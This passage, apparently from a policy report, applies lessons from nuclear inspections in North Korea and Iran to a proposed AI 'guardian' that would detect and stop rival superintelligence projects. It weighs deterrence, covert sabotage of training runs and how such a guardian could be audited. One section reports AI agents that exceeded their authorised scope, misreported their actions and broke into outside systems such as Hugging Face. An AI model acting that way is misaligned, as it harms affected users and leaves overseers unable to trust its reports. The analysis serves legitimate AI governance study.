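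Blix first asked for an informal visit, which he thought North Korea would find easier to accept. On 9 February 1993 he formally requested a special inspection, which the agency had never demanded at an undeclared site. North Korea refused, saying that both sites were military. The agency's board studied the evidence in a closed session and backed Blix on 25 February. On 12 March, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 1 April, and on 11 May the council voted to "invite" the country to meet its obligations.

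The inspectors had done their part by then. Within a year of the first declaration, they had shown that it was probably false, identified two places to look and taken the case to the only body that could compel access. The council sent only an invitation because its members could not agree on anything stronger, and China abstained even from that vote.

In June 1993, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect and agreed to admit inspectors to its declared sites, but it continued to obstruct them. In May 1994, it unloaded its reactor so hastily that inspectors could no longer use the arrangement of the fuel to work out how much plutonium it had made. The United States proposed sanctions, and North Korea warned that sanctions would mean war. Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang and calmed the crisis.

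The two governments signed the Agreed Framework that October. North Korea froze its plutonium plants under IAEA monitoring in return for the promise of fuel oil and two modern power reactors worth about $4 billion. Inspectors would have to wait at least five to seven years to see the suspected waste sites.

The inspectors never saw the sites under the deal. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) records 17 rounds of technical talks without progress on the main issues. In October 2002, American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, and the consortium supplying the oil suspended deliveries. In December, North Korea cut the agency's seals, disabled its cameras and ordered its inspectors to leave. It withdrew from the treaty in January 2003, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. On 9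 October 2006, more than 13 years after Blix's request, it tested a nuclear bomb. The Security Council imposed sanctions five days later.

The Agreed Framework froze North Korea's work on a larger reactor for eight years. The reactor had been due for completion in 1995 and could have produced 40 to 50 kg of plutonium a year, enough for five to ten warheads. But the agreement rewarded North Korea for halting new production and postponed the inspection that could have shown how much plutonium it already had.

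### Iran since June 2025

Israel attacked Iran before the Security Council had considered Iran's latest violation. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. That day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. The visit never took place because Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on the 13th. *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that the agency still has not confirmed where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

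The United States joined the attack later in June. The agency withdrew its inspectors because of the danger, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran later allowed some visits to undamaged sites, but a new war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear facilities were attacked again. Since that month, inspectors have worked only at the Bushehr power reactor, according to a statement by four Western governments reported in Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. In June 2026, Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending the war, and the IAEA's director-general, Rafael Grossi, said that inspections would go ahead (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). The only inspection that followed was a visit to Bushehr in September.

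The most worrying material is uranium enriched to as much as 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach the roughly 90% used in weapons. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of it just before the first strikes. That contains up to 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further, based on the agency's significant quantity of 25 kg. The agency believes that more than 200 kg of the material remains at one site, but it has been unable to check. It aims to detect any diversion of such material within a month, but by November 2026 it had gone about 18 months without continuity of knowledge.

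On 9 September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. It had postponed this step three times since finding Iran in non-compliance, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). After the last such report, in 2006, the council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when it refused. Those sanctions helped produce the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive inspections. But the United States left the deal in 2018, and the UN sanctions returned in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

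A repeat is unlikely because Russia and China voted against the new referral and can veto any council action. An analyst quoted in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) called the referral "an exercise in futility". At a council meeting in October, Grossi asked Iran to give inspectors immediate access. According to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*, Russia and China opposed putting the subject on the agenda. They lost that vote and could not block the result, because the veto does not apply to procedural matters.

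Iran's position had barely changed by the end of November. Its deputy foreign minister said inspectors could visit the damaged sites only once the war had permanently ended and Iran's other conditions were met, Asharq Al-Awsat reports. On 29 November, the head of its nuclear programme argued that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

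Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran also blames the attacks for its alleged non-compliance. The attacks did cause the present dispute over access to the bombed sites, but the board's original finding came a day before they began and concerned uranium traces that the agency had been investigating for years.

### What a refusal proves

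In its November report, the agency wrote that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared material, Hürriyet Daily News reports. That leaves open whether Iran has diverted any. The uranium may still be where Iran stored it, or under rubble. Grossi has also said there is no indication that Iran has tried to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities. In North Korea, by contrast, inspectors had already found evidence of undeclared plutonium in samples before they asked to see the two sites.

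How much a refusal reveals depends on how likely an innocent party would be to refuse. Suppose outsiders think there is a 30% chance that a state is hiding something, that a guilty state refuses inspection 90% of the time, and that an innocent one refuses only 10% of the time. After a refusal, the chance of guilt rises to

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 79%

But if the state fears another attack, it may refuse even when innocent, because an inventory of its uranium would also help the attackers choose targets. If innocent states in that position refuse 70% of the time, a refusal raises the chance of guilt only to 36%.

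A situation can be dangerous even when the evidence of guilt is weak. Enough uranium for ten bombs is a serious danger if nobody outside Iran knows where it is, even if Iran has no plan to use it. A guardian would face the same problem if a company refused to explain what 100,000 chips were doing. It might have to act before it knew whether the company was guilty, so its first response should be one that an innocent company could recover from.

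### How likely a penalty must be

Iklé's argument can be written as a simple condition. Let G be what a violator gains if it succeeds and L what it loses if others catch and punish it, both compared with obeying the rules. If p is the chance that they do so, the violator's expected gain is

(1 − p)G − pL

Violation does not pay when this is negative, which means that

p > G / (G + L)

| Prize compared with penalty | Chance of punishment must exceed |
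|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times as large | 80% |
| 9 times as large | 90% |
| 99 times as large | 99% |
| 999 times as large | 99.9% |

Iklé's complaint about restorative responses follows directly. If the response only returns the violator to where it would have been had it complied, the violator risks nothing by trying. L is then zero and the threshold is 100%, so only certain detection would deter it.

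The chance p combines two others, the chance d that somebody detects the violation and the chance r that an effective response follows:

p = d × r

If inspectors detect 95% of violations but governments respond effectively to only 30% of those, a violation has a 28.5% chance of meeting an effective response. That is too low to deter cheating even when the penalty is as large as the prize, and better instruments could raise it only to 30%. In North Korea's case, the chance of detection turned out to be high and the chance of an effective response very low.

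G could be enormous if the prize is a rival superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state with sole possession of one might gain complete dominance over every other country. The penalty is limited, because a government can lose little more than its power and a company little more than all its money. If the prize seems 99 times as large as the penalty, the guardian needs a 99% chance of stopping and punishing the attempt.

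The chance of finding a secret data centre might be much lower. If it were 30% and the guardian always responded to a detection, deterrence would require a penalty more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as large as the prize. When the prize is ruling the world, it is hard to think of a large enough penalty that would not be monstrous.

A government may see less to gain from building a superintelligence if it expects to lose control of it. Hendrycks and colleagues think loss of control is likely if AI systems improve themselves at full speed with little human supervision. But they also expect that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control because losing to a rival seems just as bad. A guardian that reliably stopped everyone from building a superintelligence could weaken this motive, since no government would need to build one just to keep a rival from doing so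 first.

Deterrence would not be enough, because some people will miscalculate and others may not care about the penalty. If 100 groups try anyway and the guardian has an independent 99% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. New START could work despite a few hidden warheads, but a guardian may not be able to tolerate a single finished rival, so it has to stop the attempts it fails to deter.

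### Detection in time

Detection also has to come early enough for a response to work. If an inspector needs time D to detect a project and others need time R to stop it, then both must fit within the time C that the project takes to finish:

D + R < C

More than 14 years passed between the first suspicious samples from North Korea and its bomb test, but nobody gained access to the waste sites in that time. A rival AI project would probably leave much less time to respond. At 40% of full speed, a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips could perform 10^26 operations in about a month and 10^27 in just under ten months. After finding Iran in non-compliance, the IAEA's board took 15 months to report it to the Security Council, and the report did not require Iran to do anything.

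A slow response also makes detection less useful. If a secret project takes 12 months and the response takes three, a discovery in the last three months comes too late to help.

| Time needed to respond | Chance of discovery early enough to stop the project |
|---|---|
| 1 day | About 72% |
| 3 months | 61% |
| 9 months | 27% |
| 12 months or more | 0% |

The p in the deterrence condition should therefore be the chance of a timely discovery. Cutting the response time from nine months to a day raises this chance from 27% to about 72%, even with the same inspection instruments.

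A guardian could also gain time by looking for preparations. A developer needs chips, buildings and electricity before training, so detecting an undeclared purchase or construction project may give months of warning. If the developer instead diverts an existing data centre, the guardian may have only days or hours.

Missing the deadline could be much worse for a guardian than for an arms inspector. Governments still found ways to contain North Korea after its nuclear test. But a finished rival AI, unlike a bomb, might copy itself to other machines, improve itself or help its owner resist, so the guardian's chance of stopping it could fall sharply as soon as training ended.

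### An enforcer that nobody can veto

Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW can force a government to comply. As Wasil points out, they can investigate and report, and the OPCW can suspend a member's privileges, but serious penalties depend on states and the Security Council. In 2021 the OPCW suspended Syria's privileges, but Russia, which supported Syria, blocked stronger measures in the council.

A guardian able to act by itself would fix this failure. It could raise r, the chance of an effective response, from 30% to nearly 100%, and act within minutes, without having to persuade distant governments that a violation threatened them. But a fast, reliable response could not make up for poor detection. If the guardian found only 30% of secret projects, p would still be at most 30%.

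The drawback is that nobody could refuse the guardian. North Korea used its right to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Russia suspended New START when it no longer wanted inspectors. The option to exit weakened these treaties but also made them easier to join, because a government could accept limits without surrendering its last means of protecting itself. The permanent members of the Security Council kept a veto for similar reasons. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both have one, and they would give up the most by accepting a guardian they could not overrule.

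States might agree to a rule with no exit, because each would benefit from knowing that the others could not leave. But the agreement would also bind later governments and generations that never accepted it. A country that wanted to leave 30 years later would be living under an authority it could not remove, even if an earlier government had consented to it freely.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. As a compromise, a guardian's mandate could apply the same rule to enforcement. The guardian could pause a suspicious training run immediately, and the pause would last until a council voted to lift it. Disagreement within the council would no longer prevent action, and the council could still correct a mistake if enough members agreed. A three-quarters threshold might make it too hard for an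 innocent small state to get a pause lifted, while a simple majority might let a powerful state bully the council into releasing its project.

This restores some of the right to object, but not the right to leave. It also works only if the guardian obeys the vote, which no state could force it to do.

### Pausing the machines or sabotaging them

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a deterrence proposal from Hendrycks and colleagues, has no central enforcer. It relies on states being able to disable one another's AI projects. Large data centres are vulnerable to hackers, disloyal staff and missiles, and burying them would be slow and extremely expensive. States would set out in advance how their responses could escalate, so that nobody mistook a limited cyberattack for the start of a war.

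The left column of this table follows their example of an escalation ladder. The right column gives a more open sequence that a guardian might use.

| Sabotage between states | Graduated response by a guardian |
|---|---|
| Spy on developers' messages, devices and buildings | Ask the owner for an explanation and order the preservation of records |
| Secretly degrade training or make chips fail | Announce a pause of the suspect run |
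| Openly attack cooling, power or code | Stop deliveries of chips and cut power to the site |
| Bomb data centres or their power plants | Disable the chips |
| Attack many data centres or threaten other assets | No equivalent |

Hendrycks and colleagues favor covert sabotage partly because training often fails for ordinary reasons, so an attack can leave few signs and cause little diplomatic trouble. But this secrecy weakens deterrence. A developer who thinks a run failed because of a software fault has not learned that violations have consequences, and may start again. Developers might also blame a rival for genuine faults. Hendrycks and colleagues try to solve this by making each state's readiness to sabotage widely known, but a developer still could not tell whether sabotage caused a particular failure. An acknowledged guardian that has to state its grounds could not use covert sabotage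 without breaking its own rules.

Sabotage can also make later inspection harder. In Iran, the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three main enrichment plants, which probably set back enrichment considerably. They also left the agency unable to monitor the uranium those plants had already produced. Iran says it built underground sites because it feared such attacks. Attacks on AI projects could likewise encourage developers to disperse their chips and hide the next data centre better. Until somebody finds the 440 kg of uranium, it may remain unclear whether the strikes reduced the danger overall.

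The guardian could let an owner refuse entry on condition that the machines stay off until a court or council settles the dispute. Such a pause would work much better for computing than for uranium, because chips that are switched off cannot train anything, while a state that refuses inspectors can still move or enrich its uranium as diplomats argue. For a large data centre, outsiders could check that the machines were off from the electricity supply and the cooling equipment, without seeing any of the owner's secrets. If the suspicion proved false, the guardian could compensate the owner for the lost computing time.

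A pause would preserve a limited right to refuse inspection. It would work less well for a data centre that also served hospitals or banks, because it could hurt people who had nothing to do with the dispute. The guardian might have to pause only the suspect chips, which would require instruments inside the building. A pause would be even harder to check in a cluster small enough to look like an ordinary office. The owner could also send a partly trained model to another site before the power went off.

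Reversibility matters because most alarms could be false. In the earlier example with 10,000 lawful data centres and a 1% yearly false-alarm rate, only 4% of searches found a violation. A guardian that sabotaged every site that set off an alarm would damage about 24 lawful sites for each one in violation. If it paused the sites instead, it would owe the owners of the lawful ones an apology and compensation.

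Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, which could spare harmless data centres from attack. They also suggest that several states could jointly hold off-switches for dangerous projects. Joint control would protect governments from the enforcer better than a guardian acting alone would, but if all the states had to agree before using a switch, the problem of the divided council would return.

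The steps in the right column also require enough time to take them in order. An owner can answer a question about a chip purchase within a week, well before training begins. If a forbidden run could finish in three hours, the guardian would have to pause the machines first and ask for an explanation afterwards.

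## Whether the guardian's own watching would stay limited

A guardian that can switch off a data centre before asking any questions has more power over the owner than any arms inspector has had. The owner's protection is the mandate, which helps only if the guardian keeps to it and other people can tell whether it does. A secret guardian would have no public mandate, but it might be better at finding rivals. Anyone arguing for an acknowledged guardian has to account for this possible disadvantage of openness.

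### An open guardian and a hidden one

Imagine a company that wants to build a rival AI and needs 20,000 chips, a large building and 100 people who know the plan.

If the guardian is open, the directors know from the start that it will try to stop them. Some boards would drop the idea, but the others can study the published limits, disguise the cooling equipment and buy chips through intermediaries. A hidden guardian doesn't deter anyone, but nobody takes precautions against it. Turchin gives a wartime example of the advantage of secrecy. The Allies could tell that their codebreaking was ahead of Germany's partly because Germany didn't switch to harder codes. If the Germans had learned that the Allies were reading their messages, they would have switched.

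Next, the company buys its chips. An open guardian can require it to declare them, so an undeclared site is itself a violation, and the guardian can act before it has worked out what the chips are for. A hidden guardian, which cannot demand declarations, could read registers that governments keep for other reasons, but otherwise it would have to infer the purpose of every large purchase, most of which are innocent.

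The company's staff are also more likely to report it under an open guardian, because an engineer with doubts knows whom to tell. An open guardian that offered rewards and protection might raise each person's yearly chance of reporting the project from 1% to 3%. The chance of at least one report in a year would rise from 63% to 95% for 100 people, and from 10% to 26% for ten. A hidden guardian would hear from an informant only if it intercepted what she told the police or a newspaper.

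An open guardian that then stops the project gives its reasons, but a hidden one loses the deterrent effect, as states do when they sabotage each other covertly.

A concealed guardian would also probably have to do more monitoring, as Tegmark pointed out, because it has to know who might notice it, such as an engineer who looks into an odd fault or the journalist she calls about it. It therefore has a reason to watch people who have nothing to do with any AI project. If the aim is to keep the watching limited, this is a strong argument against secrecy.

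### When secrecy helps

Whether a hidden guardian would stop more rivals depends on how many projects openness deters and how much harder it makes the rest to find. Let h be the share of projects that a hidden guardian finds in time, o the share of undeterred projects that an open one finds, and s the share that openness deters. The open guardian lets fewer rivals through if

s > 1 − (1 − h)/(1 − o)

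The percentages in this table are only illustrations.

| Rival project | Hidden guardian finds | Open guardian finds | Share that openness must deter to do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too large for anyone to hide | 99% | 99% | Any share at all |
| Easy to see unless its owner hides it | 95% | 60% | 88% |
| Small enough to pass for an office | 10% | 5% | 5% |

Secrecy helps most for the mid-sized projects in the middle row, which by Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates use roughly 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips today. Precautions make little difference to a huge project, which everyone can see anyway, or to a tiny one, which hardly anyone can see.

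Deterring 88% of such projects would be difficult when success would mean having a superintelligence. But informants and sales records could make concealment less effective. If they raised the open guardian's detection rate from 60% to 80%, the guardian would have to deter only 75% of projects. The hidden guardian's advantage also applies mainly to companies and private groups, because governments already hide their projects from one another and would probably take much the same precautions whether or not they knew about a guardian.

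A hidden guardian may not stay hidden for long. If each intervention has a 5% chance of exposing it, 50 interventions have about a 92% chance of exposing it at least once. People would then discover that a powerful machine had been watching them under rules they had never seen. The guardian would have lost the advantage of surprise and have no agreed limits to point to.

An open guardian can keep some of that advantage by publishing its rules but not where it will search next. New START inspectors did this by naming the base they would inspect only after landing. A guardian could publish which kinds of places it may search and on what grounds, without listing the signs that made it suspicious of a particular site. It would eventually have to reveal those signs to a court, or nobody could dispute them.

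### After the first missed project

Eventually somebody would probably get a project past the guardian, or come close. If the project had used 1,000 chips in an old warehouse, people would ask why the guardian had not been searching warehouses. The IAEA faced the same kind of question after Iraq, and the wider powers it gained through the Additional Protocol were mostly an improvement. But a government that thought the protocol too intrusive could decline to ratify it, while a guardian's wider search would apply to everyone.

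A small change in the rules could greatly increase how much the guardian watches. Looking for data centres above 0.1 megawatts instead of 10 would add thousands of sites, mixed in with millions of ordinary businesses that use similar amounts of electricity.

The guardian could reach the same conclusion without a failure. Suppose its goal is to minimise the chance that a rival kills everyone, and installing cameras in a million more buildings would cut that chance by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, the cameras would save 8,000 lives on average. A guardian that weighed harms against benefits this way would approve almost any search, because it could always reduce the risk a little further. Tegmark's gatekeeper is supposed to interfere as little as necessary, but this does not help much if the gatekeeper decides what is necessary. The limits have to bind the guardian even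 when it calculates that breaking them would be better.

What the guardian searches for can also expand. Turchin's plan begins with preventing a dangerous superintelligence, but its AI Police also control biological risks, nuclear weapons and any other source of global risk. Each addition is understandable, since a machine that can find a hidden data centre might also find a hidden germ laboratory. But germ laboratories can be small, so looking for them would require much closer watching than looking for large data centres.

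If each scare widens the guardian's search by a fifth and nothing narrows it again, the search will be about 6.2 times as wide after ten scares (1.2^10). Public demand could drive this growth even if the guardian never asked for more power, because people would know about a project the guardian missed, but most would never hear about the innocent businesses that a wider search disturbed.

### Rules that might hold

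A mandate that nobody could change would go out of date as algorithms improved. One answer is to let a council lower the training limit by an ordinary vote, but require something closer to a constitutional amendment before the guardian could search homes and personal devices. If a rival AI could ever be built on an ordinary home computer, this arrangement could not keep people both safe and unwatched. People would then have to choose openly between safety and privacy, and the guardian could not make that choice for them.

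Expiry dates would counter the tendency of powers to accumulate. Suppose a scare every two years widens the search by a fifth, but each extension lapses after five years unless the council votes to renew it. If the council renews none, no more than three will be in force at once, and the search will never be more than about 1.7 times its original width. The MIRI draft treaty also sets expiry dates for emergency changes to its limits.

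The whole guardian could also expire. According to LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, Goertzel's AI Nanny might delay the Singularity until a set date, until certain conditions were met, or permanently. A date is easier to check, but developers could stockpile chips and start training as soon as it passed. A condition such as "once researchers know how to build a safe superintelligence" fits the purpose better, but somebody has to judge when it has been met, and if that is the guardian, it may never find the evidence good enough.

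Human approval of searches would work only if there were few requests. A panel of judges could examine 100 requests a year, or about two a week, but with 100,000 a year, or 274 a day, it would soon approve them by routine. Even at two a week, the judges would usually hear only the guardian's account of the evidence. They would need an advocate for the owner, with technical help independent of the guardian.

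The guardian could also publish a log of every search, perhaps after a delay to protect ongoing investigations. As with a state's list of nuclear sites, an auditor could check that the log was correct but not that it was complete. At declared data centres, the owner could keep a second record of every question the guardian's instruments received, and the auditor could compare it with the log. If the guardian had secretly broken into a telephone, neither record would show it.

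### Who can inspect the inspector?

*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues), also from the Uppsala research event of April 2026, examined 99 verification mechanisms from treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In agreements between two states, the parties inspected each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms, or 95%. In agreements with more members, they did so under 53% of the mechanisms, and international bodies carried out the inspections under the rest.

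Chennery and colleagues also found that international bodies carried out nine of the 13 challenge inspections in the data, though they accounted for only 21% of all the mechanisms. They tended to have access to whole areas, while states that inspected each other looked more closely at particular items. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that international inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often. Like the international bodies, a guardian would have wide access and instruments that run continuously, and the parties it inspected would not inspect it in return.

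A second team tried to measure how strong each treaty's verification was. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, built a score from 0 to 100 out of six variables:

- the number of mechanisms for checking compliance (weight 2.0)
- how deep the inspectors' access goes (2.0)
- whether inspections start automatically or a party can delay or refuse them (1.5)
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover (1.5)
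- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- what the treaty provides on national technical means

The last two carry less weight because Wan and colleagues regard them as part of the institutional framework rather than direct checks on weapons. Users can change the weights and see how the ranking changes.

| Agreement | Score | Who inspected |
|---|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 | The two parties inspected each other |
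| New START | 56.84 | The two parties inspected each other |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 | The two parties inspected each other |
| 2015 Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 | The IAEA inspected Iran |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 | Members flew over one another's territory |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 | Nobody |

Wan and colleagues found that agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk ones, but the weapons' danger did not explain which agreements scored highest. They attribute those scores to "political symmetry", meaning that Washington and Moscow were equally motivated and equally able to insist on strict checks.

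The explanation is plausible for the first three treaties, but less so for the Iran deal, which ranks fourth even though Iran did not inspect anyone. The Antarctic Treaty lets members inspect one another's stations, yet scores only 17.35. The weights also matter, since they give little credit for independent inspectors, who are more common in the larger treaties. The score measures what a treaty provides for, so New START still scores 56.84 even though Russia closed its bases to inspectors in 2022.

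The Uppsala teams also disagree about the size of their shared database. Wan's team and Chennery's report 31 agreements, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues report 33 for what appear to be the same 99 mechanisms. The difference does not affect the figure of 58 out of 61, but two missing treaties could slightly change the average scores.

Even so, the data raise a problem for an acknowledged guardian, because the strictest inspections have mostly been reciprocal and no state could inspect a superintelligence on equal terms. If humans are to the guardian as chimpanzees are to humans, as in Goertzel's comparison, then humans auditing it would be like chimpanzees supervising a person.

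A second superintelligence, if one existed, could keep the guardian's watching limited. Turchin mentions a "semi-stable" balance between two AIs, each backed by a superpower, which might together act as a kind of AI Nanny. He expects this to work much less well than a single AI Nanny, because each side would have reason to rush for a decisive lead. It would also contradict the guardian's purpose, since each AI would be the kind of rival the other was built to prevent.

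The remaining option is to audit what the guardian has access to instead of what it thinks. Its own chips and buildings would go on the public register, like everyone else's. Humans would own the cameras, meters and cables, and would disconnect any that the mandate did not allow. An auditor would not need to understand the guardian's reasoning to confirm that no instrument is attached to a hospital. The guardian could still infer a great deal from little data, and this approach assumes that it has not secretly acquired other instruments.

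States could also watch the guardian with their own satellites and sensors. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, all ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with national technical means, and all seven that forbid concealment, come from treaties between two states. A guardian's mandate could include both prohibitions, which would forbid it to blind the satellites watching its facilities or to disguise those facilities. But if it broke either rule, states would still need a way to make it stop.

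### A council or nobody

A human council can correct a guardian that serves it, by changing a foolish search rule or ordering the guardian to stop if it starts to exceed its mandate. But the council would also control the most powerful surveillance system in the world, and might use it against journalists or political opponents. Turchin warns that people with selfish aims can corrupt a government, and that a world government built on AI surveillance could become totalitarian and extremely corrupt.

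A guardian that nobody controls avoids that danger, because no minister can order it to spy on an opposition party. Tegmark's gatekeeper is an example, since its builders set its goal permanently. It would survive coups and bad elections, but so would any mistake in its goal. If the builders defined "rival" so broadly that it included ordinary medical software, nobody could correct the definition.

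A better design might make it easier for the council to restrict the guardian than to widen its searches. The council could narrow a search or stop the guardian at any time by a simple majority. To widen a search, it would need a larger majority, a public reason and an expiry date, and the guardian would refuse any order outside the mandate. A corrupt council could then weaken the guardian but not turn it into a private spy service. Weakening it would still be dangerous, since a country that controlled the council might switch the guardian off just as its own project neared completion.

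All this assumes the guardian will obey orders to stop and refuse orders that exceed its mandate. Nobody yet knows how to build a superintelligence that reliably does both.

### Is a limited guardian easier to make safe?

If Muehlhauser and Salamon are right that building a safe AI Nanny requires first solving nearly all the problems of safe superintelligence, limiting the guardian's task would not make it much easier to build.

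The reasons probably lie in four requirements. The guardian has to understand vague human ideas, such as what counts as a rival or as interference. It has to keep the same goal as it learns and improves. It must accept correction even when that makes it more likely to fail, and it has to be powerful enough to defeat anyone who resists. A superintelligence built to run the economy or cure diseases would also have to meet the first three requirements, but the fourth makes errors in the others more dangerous.

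Turchin replies by proposing a nanny AI below superintelligence. He relies partly on Alex Mennen's argument that an AI which does not rapidly improve itself is easier to align, because people can monitor its goals more easily and it will interpret those goals more as they do. This argument is more convincing for inspection than for enforcement. Software that compares electricity records with declared work has a narrow job, and engineers can test it on old data. To stop every rival, a guardian might have to outwit a government that expects it, and even with that narrow purpose it could need broad abilities, including persuasion, hacking and strategy.

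A weaker machine also has a shorter useful life. Turchin expects that a decisive lead based on narrow AI might last no more than a year. He adds that any world government created by such a lead might fail to foresee new dangers if it did not develop more advanced AI, and would face the control problems again if it did. So the reply works best for a temporary inspector that leaves enforcement to human institutions, which would again have to respond in time.

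### Systems that exceed their authority

Present AI systems do not reliably stay within the limits their users set. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests, the model tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. It sometimes described its actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

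Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks. OpenAI had been trying to reduce what it calls "model laziness", or stopping before the job is done. Jain said it was hard to make a model that pushed through obstacles but stayed within its permitted scope. A guardian would face an extreme version of this conflict, because its obstacles would include locked buildings, privacy laws and the terms of its own mandate.

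Other OpenAI systems had gone further. That summer, agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from it and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists further intrusions, including one into Australia's public health insurance system, and more than 50 cases in which agents posted users' images on photo-sharing sites. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested that allegation.

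These systems are not superintelligent, and later ones may behave better. OpenAI plans to use the same underlying model in future versions, with training that rewards the correct behaviour. Its tests caught the problem in GPT-6.1 Astra before release, which is some evidence that developers can detect such failures. But if a model can misreport its actions in a test, auditors cannot rely on a published log that is the guardian's own account of its searches.

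### Outside evaluators at the AI companies

In the same month, two leading AI companies promised to let outsiders watch them from inside. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company would give independent evaluators desks, access badges and a view of its training and safety procedures. Ough (2026) reports in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* that the evaluators could publish their main findings without editorial control, including what access they had or had not received. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Ough noted that such initiatives do not always last. OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" safety unit in 2023 and dissolved it within a year.

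In October, Anthropic acted on its promise and began to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help criminals or competitors, so it wanted outsiders to examine the evidence and report their conclusions. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but conceded that the comparison was imperfect. Members of the METR team may not share the work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects.

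The negotiations were not easy. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets, though Anthropic later became more open. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

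OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, has the arrangement closest in size to METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
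| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | An agreed scope for each stage |
| Control over publication | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
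| If the evaluator objects | METR can dispute redactions publicly | Apollo Research can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Apollo Research may publish what it learns from OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Apollo Research may also report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge because they do not provide employee-level access. The criticism about access seems right for Apollo Research, whose access depends on the question under study. OpenAI said the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies agreed to outside assessments.

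Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason for such access. Outsiders used to test a model shortly before its release, but the Hugging Face break-in happened much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion, but the timing of the incident supports it. Auditing a guardian once, before it took up its duties, and then relying on the result would be an equivalent mistake.

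Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation programmes may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Letting evaluators publish what access they were denied helps with the first problem. This would be especially useful with a guardian, because auditors who could not follow its reasoning could still report that it had refused to show them a particular instrument or record.

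The companies chose their own evaluators and negotiated the terms, which concerned experts who spoke to Reuters. Governments can still pass laws that require better arrangements, as they have for banks. They would have much less leverage over a guardian already in operation, so before anyone switched it on, its mandate would have to name the auditors, fund them from an independent budget and guarantee their access.
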